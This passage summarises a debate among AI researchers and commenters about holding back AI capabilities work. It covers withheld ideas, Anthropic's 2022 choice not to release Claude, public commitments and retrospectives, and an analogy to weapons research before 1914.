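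Jan Kulveit's group in Prague held back ideas including giving language models space to write out their thinking, and building software around them to help them carry out long tasks. Both later became central to commercial AI. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued them, it might have grown instead of struggling, and its members might have become richer and more famous. He says that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

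It is hard to give people credit for withholding dangerous ideas, because anyone can claim to have done so. One commenter suggested publishing a hash of each idea, a short code that conceals a text but can later prove that the author had written it. Another had considered this but found that proving an idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A third guessed that having an idea is only a small part of the work of advancing capabilities, in which case keeping ideas quiet achieves less than refusing to do the engineering.

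Kulveit concludes that most people cannot keep making such sacrifices and that a community should try to reward good behaviour instead. Ngo is more interested in small groups that can already do it. He expects groups that respect people for turning down jobs to achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small for a while.

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 may have been the most consequential act of restraint. One commenter thinks that if Anthropic had released its model first, his grandmother would probably now be using Claude instead of ChatGPT, and politicians would take Anthropic more seriously. Another commenter also wishes Anthropic had released first. Anyone who prefers Anthropic to OpenAI can therefore argue that holding back did harm. Anyone defending restraint by its results has to answer such arguments with the same uncertain counterfactuals that AI builders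 use.

### Choosing for everyone in a similar position

Ngo proposes several safeguards against bad reasoning. One is to assume that you are choosing for many people besides yourself, because others may copy you or be reasoning as you do. He thinks underestimating your influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it. He compares people who join a race in order to improve it slightly to investors who knowingly buy into a bubble, expecting to sell before it bursts, and so make it bigger.

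In the earlier example of three laboratories, A could truthfully say that its chatbot came only two months before the next one. Under Ngo's rule, A would instead consider the effect of all three holding back, which was a delay of twelve months. That is a better way to think if the others would follow A's example. If they wouldn't, A's holding back delays chatbots by only two months, and A loses its customers to B. One commenter argues that people's decisions in AI are much less closely linked than Ngo supposes.

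The rule can also give opposite answers. One commenter concluded that it would be a disaster if everyone who fears AI left the companies at once, because only people without that fear would be left to build it. Whether the rule tells a researcher to leave depends on who counts as being in a similar position, and a researcher who wants to stay can choose a group that justifies staying. Another commenter thought that anyone worried about rationalisation should prefer standard methods, such as ordinary economics, because other people can check how they were applied.

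### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Ngo also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so when one of those beliefs proves false or their reasons change. He prefers statements by individuals, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, employees and supporters could have responded when Anthropic began to push the frontier.

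Publishing a commitment doesn't guarantee that a company will keep it, but it does make a change of course harder to hide. Anthropic's history gives some support to this. The company published its commitment to pause, so when it removed the commitment, everyone could see what had changed, and critics cited the removal nine months later. But nobody can settle what Anthropic's leaders promised about staying behind the frontier, because they never published a clear promise.

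Marks did roughly what Ngo asks when he said he would rethink his career if Ngo could show that work like his had made things worse. But neither of them knows how to settle that question. A more useful statement would name an observable event. For instance, a researcher might promise to resign if her company released a model before her team had finished testing it.

People also have a duty to write retrospectives on their decisions. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing one about RLHF, but finds it defensive and says that the original version did not mention ChatGPT. He thinks very few of the field's other influential figures, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have written anything similar. People tend to be kind to themselves when they review their own decisions, but their reviews give critics specific claims to dispute. Habryka and Christiano gave their estimates of ChatGPT's effect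 in the comments on Christiano's retrospective, where Christiano also corrected one of his own arguments. Writing a retrospective takes little effort and does not prevent anyone from doing useful work.

### Distrusting what nobody can check

Ngo's strictest proposal is that the community should treat arguments that depend on hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. He would accept such an argument from someone he was confident would expose an employer's bad behaviour or publicly oppose a boss's harmful research plan. He does not consider donations or veganism strong evidence of integrity, because he thinks altruism is a separate trait, as Bankman-Fried showed.

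The commenter who saw no good alternative to reasoning about counterfactuals objected that this norm would exclude too many good plans and demand too much conformity. Ngo replied that researchers whose field had advanced capabilities should find an alternative or "go sit on a beach somewhere". The commenter thought it would be a loss if everyone quit, because the field's work had done more good than harm.

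His objection is strong, because hardly any plan for reducing AI risk would pass Ngo's test. MIRI kept its research private because it believed publishing would speed up AI, a belief that is very hard to check. People who want an early pause have to assume it will not use up political support that would be more valuable later, a danger the AI researcher Carl Shulman has raised. Ngo's exception for people of proven integrity makes the norm less severe, but its effect then depends on who judges their integrity. A more modest norm would require stronger evidence the more the speaker stood to gain. An engineer who argued for taking a lucrative job at an AI company would then need better evidence than one who argued for turning it down.

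If people can't rely on predicted results, they need something else to guide them. One reader of the first part of Ngo's series suggested asking a five-year-old, and listed obvious rules such as telling the truth and not founding capabilities companies. Another asked where to draw the line, and whether people who fear AI should refuse to use ChatGPT or dismiss superintelligence as hype in the hope of bursting the AI bubble.

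People can rationalise their way around rules too. Two people who value honesty may disagree about whether it forbids only lies or also requires correcting every important false impression. A defender of rules replied that once a community has formed around a rule, changing it is difficult and noticeable, whereas a consequentialist can present a convenient change of mind as a response to new evidence. The companies' records partly support this. Google kept its published list of forbidden AI uses for nearly seven years, and Anthropic kept its commitment to pause for more than two. Both companies dropped these rules when competition made them inconvenient, but they had to do it in public.

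### Weapons researchers before the First World War

Ngo compares the current AI race to the years before 1914, when each government could give sensible-sounding reasons for arming itself. Marks thinks the comparison best fits people who want their favourite company to win. He sees his own work as closer to that of an army medic or, less comfortably, an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help the army fight.

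Ngo likes the engineer comparison and extends it. He imagines a group in 1905 that foresees a terrible war and wants to prevent it. Its warnings about modern weapons inspire several governments to set up research departments. Some of the group's leaders join them and develop weapons so accurate that they attract huge investment. Soon people who want to prevent the war usually go to work on accurate weapons. Ngo says the group is then dead, because it can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are rationalising or lying.

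The story does not show that the engineers made things worse, because Ngo made up the amount of investment that followed. Suppose accurate weapons cut civilian deaths per attack from ten to five. If armies then make 300 attacks instead of 100, deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,500. If they make 150, deaths fall to 750. Marks and Ngo disagree about the size of the equivalent increase for AI, which cannot be worked out from the weapons comparison.

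The story is more convincing about what happens to the group. Even if accurate weapons save lives, people who want to stop the war will find it harder to organise once many of them depend on the arms industry for work. Marks suggested that Ngo might want him to stop describing his research as "AI safety", because the label helps companies recruit people for capabilities work. Marks thought this made a lot of sense, but his policy is to stay out of public disputes between groups and to write about subjects he knows well. Ngo answered that he was mainly concerned with whether people judge their own work by a kind of reasoning that is easily corrupted, and less with the label.

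Marks tests his motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to read his research. If so, he probably isn't doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. He admits he has been publishing less, and that this may be a bad sign. He says some of the unpublished work is routine or reveals details of Anthropic's training methods. Some would also make models more valuable, he adds, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. Ngo expects people who design weapons targeting systems would have trouble publishing too.
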